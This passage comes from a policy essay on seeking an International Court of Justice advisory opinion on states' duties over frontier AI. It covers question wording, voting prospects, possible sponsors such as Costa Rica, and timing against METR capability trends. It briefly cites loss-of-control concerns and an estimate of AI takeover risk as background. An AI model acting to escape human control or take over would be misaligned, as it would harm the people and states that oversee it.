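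Part (b) concerns a failure to meet the obligation, whereas the climate request concerned states that "have caused significant harm". That wording suited climate change because the planet had already warmed. In an AI request, it could limit the Court to the legal consequences of a disaster that had already happened. The sample's wording would let the judges discuss cessation before a disaster. Like the climate request, the sample keeps obligations and consequences separate.

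Sponsors cannot fully control how the judges interpret their text. The climate request singled out vulnerable states in its part on legal consequences, but the Court held that these states are in principle entitled to the same remedies as any other injured state. It said their special position depended on the underlying obligations. Papadaki questions whether this followed the General Assembly's wording and intent. AI sponsors who want the Court to consider countries with no developers of their own should therefore mention them in part (a), on obligations.

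Small changes in wording could produce very different answers:

| Wording | Likely answer |
|---|---|
| "What obligations do states have concerning AI?" | A long survey of privacy, discrimination, work and war, with little on catastrophe |
| The sample question | A general duty to supervise developers and act on warnings, probably without figures |
| "Does the right to life require states to supervise developers of the most capable AI?" | Probably a clear yes, but mainly for people in the developer's own country |
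| "Must states stop companies from training models above a fixed size?" | Probably no, because states have agreed on no such limit |
| "Is it ever lawful to build superintelligent AI?" | Possibly a split over national survival, as in 1996 |

The third wording is the safest and might suit a regional court. The last is the riskiest, because a single plausible exception would defeat a general prohibition. The nuclear request had this weakness, because it asked about "any circumstance" and the judges split over one such circumstance.

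### How states might vote

Governments have readily supported resolutions on AI. In March 2024 the General Assembly adopted a US-led resolution on safe and trustworthy AI by consensus (*The UN General Assembly Adopts US-Led Resolution*, 2024). That December it adopted a resolution on autonomous weapons by 166 votes to 3, with 15 abstentions. *Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems & International Law*, an analysis from the American Society of International Law, lists the three opponents as Belarus, North Korea and Russia.

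The UN General Assembly's October 2024 draft resolution, *Artificial intelligence in the military domain and its implications*, had 22 initial sponsors, including the United States, the United Kingdom, Brazil, Kenya, Singapore and South Korea. The draft affirmed that international law applies to military AI. Lawyers could quote that line to any of the 22 that later denied it.

These votes are weak predictors. None of them exposed a government to a finding about its own companies, and the American position has changed since 2024. At a UN meeting on international scrutiny of AI in September 2025, Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, rejected any attempt by international bodies to take central control of AI governance (Klare 2025, *UN Addresses the Promise and Perils of AI*). The United States lobbied against Vanuatu's 2026 climate resolution and would almost certainly lobby against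 a request for an opinion on AI.

China is harder to predict. It has presented itself as supporting AI governance through the United Nations, and it voted for the 2026 climate resolution, but it does not accept the Court's compulsory jurisdiction. Bloomberg columnist Catherine Thorbecke reports in *The AI arms race has a new front* (December 2026) that after Presidents Trump and Xi met in November, Trump said they had agreed on the need for some "joint guardrails". In its own account, China said AI should always remain under human control, so it would be awkward for China to call loss of control a fantasy. It could still abstain and say that the two governments should settle the matter between themselves.

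The middle powers would probably decide how large the majority was. Chatham House's *How middle powers can weather US and Chinese AI dominance* (2026) recommends that they consider "sovereign AI" strategies, which would let them develop and use AI in line with their own interests. A government worried about dependence has a reason to want legal limits on the US and China, but also a reason to avoid offending the country that supplies its chips and models. If its strategy succeeds, it will have its own frontier developers and will therefore owe whatever duty the Court finds.

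*Who will save the world from a US-China AI arms race?* argues that the job of building safety frameworks now falls to middle powers in Europe, Australia, Canada and parts of Asia, and that they must work closely with Silicon Valley. Governments that accept both points may well prefer quiet technical co-operation to a case in The Hague.

An AI request could therefore plausibly pass with many abstentions, more like the nuclear request than the climate one. The wall request passed with the votes of less than half the UN's members, because most of the others abstained. An AI request with 80 votes in favour could pass if the United States persuaded its allies to abstain but not to vote against it. The Court would have the same jurisdiction as if the request had 132 co-sponsors, but a narrow vote would strengthen opponents' argument that the judges should use their discretion to decline, and would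 make any opinion easier to dismiss.

### Who could play Vanuatu's part

Vanuatu was a persuasive sponsor because climate change was already damaging it and it had done almost nothing to cause the problem. A student movement also backed it, and dozens of other small island states shared its interest. No country can yet point to comparable damage from AI, and there is no AI equivalent of the Alliance of Small Island States.

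Costa Rica looks like the best candidate. It has no army and no frontier AI developer, and it takes a broad view of due diligence in cyberspace. It circulated the model nuclear weapons treaty in 1997 and hosted a regional conference on autonomous weapons in 2023. In 2022 a foreign ransomware gang crippled its finance ministry, and the president declared a national emergency. AI did not carry out that attack, but a Costa Rican ambassador could cite it to explain why small countries care about software that other states fail to control. As a member of the Organization of American States, Costa Rica could also request an opinion from the Inter-American Court on its own.

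Its weakness is that it relies heavily on trade with the United States. A core group from several regions would spread the pressure among its members, as Vanuatu's did. Austria is a natural partner because it has led the resolutions on autonomous weapons and helped lead the campaign for the nuclear ban treaty. Kenya, the Philippines and Singapore all sponsored the 2024 draft on military AI, although Singapore has a large technology sector to protect.

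Stop Killer Robots' *Overview of submissions to the United Nations Secretary-General* (2024) offers a longer list of governments to approach. It counts 58 submissions on autonomous weapons from states, groups of states and international organisations. A diplomat could use them to find governments that already have officials working on the subject. But a state that wants rules for autonomous weapons may not want the Court to discuss its civilian AI industry.

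### Whether an answer could come in time

The climate proceedings took 28 months from the General Assembly's request to the Opinion, but the Court can work much faster. On 19 December 2024 the General Assembly asked about Israel's obligations concerning the work of the United Nations, other organisations and other states in the Palestinian territory, and requested an answer as a priority and with the utmost urgency. The Court set an end-of-February deadline for written statements, held hearings from late April, and delivered its opinion on 22 October 2025, just over ten months after the request.

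AI develops quickly even compared with that timetable. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure* (November 2026), METR measures the length of a task by how long it would take a skilled person. It reports that the length of task AI can complete with a 50% success rate is doubling about every 3.6 months on its largely software tasks. The last column shows how much that length would grow during each of the Court's past proceedings if that rate held.

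| Request | Time to the Court's answer | Growth in AI task length at METR's rate |
|---|---|---|
| The wall (2003) | 7 months | 4 times |
| UN operations in the Palestinian territory (2024) | 10 months | 7 times |
| Nuclear weapons, General Assembly (1994) | 19 months | 39 times |
| Climate change (2023) | 28 months | About 220 times |
| Nuclear weapons, WHO (1993) | 38 months, then a refusal | About 1,500 times |

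Public models now reach up to 27 hours on METR's harder tasks with checkable answers. Seven times that is 189 hours, or more than a month of full-time work. If the trend continued for 28 months, the figure would be almost 6,000 hours, or roughly three years of work, though nobody knows whether it will last that long. But evidence filed at the start of a case as long as the climate one would describe systems that were badly out of date by the time the judges voted.

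The campaign before the request takes time too. In September 2021, Vanuatu announced its plan to seek the climate opinion, which the Court delivered 46 months later. An AI campaign that began in January 2027 and took as long would end in November 2030. That is a year after the end of the three-year period in which Paul Christiano sees a high risk of an AI takeover. If the General Assembly instead adopted an urgent request in December 2027, the Court could answer around October 2028.

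An urgent request on AI may well take longer than the ten months the Palestinian request took, and a year to 18 months seems a more realistic estimate. The Palestinian request was narrower, and the Court had examined the occupation in another opinion only months earlier. In an AI case, the judges would have to decide whether the no-harm rule extends beyond the environment, and they would need to understand disputed technical evidence. A fast schedule would also leave small governments less time to prepare, and the extensions in the climate case showed that they need it.

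The delay matters less if states ask a general question. A duty to obtain the best available information and respond to credible warnings would still make sense after several generations of models, but an opinion about a particular training method or a fixed amount of computing power might be obsolete by the time the Court delivered it. The same general duty could also require more of a government in 2030 than in 2028, because new knowledge can raise the standard of diligence (para. 284).

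### What sponsors could gain

The most useful gain would be a shared minimum standard. At present a government can call its AI policy responsible without saying what its responsibilities are. If the Court held that states must supervise frontier developers and investigate serious incidents, other governments could ask whether the United States or China had done so. They could still dispute the answers, but they would be arguing about conduct they could check.

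National judges could also use the opinion, as the Norwegian judges used the climate one. When deciding whether a regulator had acted reasonably, they could consider what international law required of it. The opinion might help governments as much as their critics. If a country kept an unsafe foreign model off its market and the developer's home state brought a trade complaint, the country could argue that it was carrying out a legal duty. *The ICJ Opinions on Palestine* (2026), from the Palestinian policy network Al-Shabaka, likewise looks to domestic and international action to turn the Court's opinions into accountability.

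An opinion might also increase pressure for a treaty. In 1996 the judges said that states had a duty to negotiate nuclear disarmament, although the General Assembly had not asked about it. They relied on a treaty article that already required such negotiations, and no equivalent exists for AI. The Court could still hold that states must co-operate in good faith on a danger that none can control alone. Negotiators could cite that finding, though it would not settle the treaty's terms.

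A request would bring some benefits before the judges answered. Governments that took part would have to put their legal views in writing, many of them for the first time, and sponsors would learn which governments accept or deny a duty. This could backfire, because many written denials would be evidence that states do not regard themselves as bound.

### What could go wrong

A finding that states have no duty at all would do the most damage, and AI companies' lawyers would cite it for decades. But it is fairly unlikely if the question includes the right to life, the firmest basis for a duty. The judges could more easily hold that the law requires states to take some care at home, but that no general rule yet protects other states from harm by AI. That would disappoint the sponsors, though governments would then know which gap a treaty has to fill.

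The more likely risk is a vague or minimal answer. Suppose the Court held that diligence requires "appropriate measures" and mentioned published safety frameworks as an example. A government could then point to a thin framework that nobody checks and say the Court had approved it. A weak standard can be worse than an unsettled one, because it gives cautious officials a reason to do no more. Sponsors could reduce this risk by filing detailed evidence on what effective supervision involves, including independent testing and the power to halt a dangerous project.

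The judges could also divide, especially if national survival became the main issue. The climate opinion was unanimous partly because the participants agreed on the science, whereas AI experts disagree about whether a catastrophe is possible at all. A vote of 8 to 7 would still produce an opinion, but governments that disliked it would cite the seven dissenting judges.

*Advancing Public Interests through Advisory Opinions* (2023) notes that public-interest requests often face political obstacles and their success depends on how people see the Court's judicial role. An AI request could strain that role. If the judges announced strict duties based on little state practice, the United States would accuse them of making law, and some governments that support the Court on climate change might agree.

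The leading AI states would probably defy an opinion, and this is the most predictable danger, but it should not decide whether to request one. Judging by their responses to earlier rulings, neither the United States nor China is likely to stop a training run because of an advisory opinion. Other countries could still apply a clear standard to the models that American and Chinese companies want to sell them. A weak opinion would hurt the sponsors more than defiance would, because it would leave those countries without a clear standard to apply.
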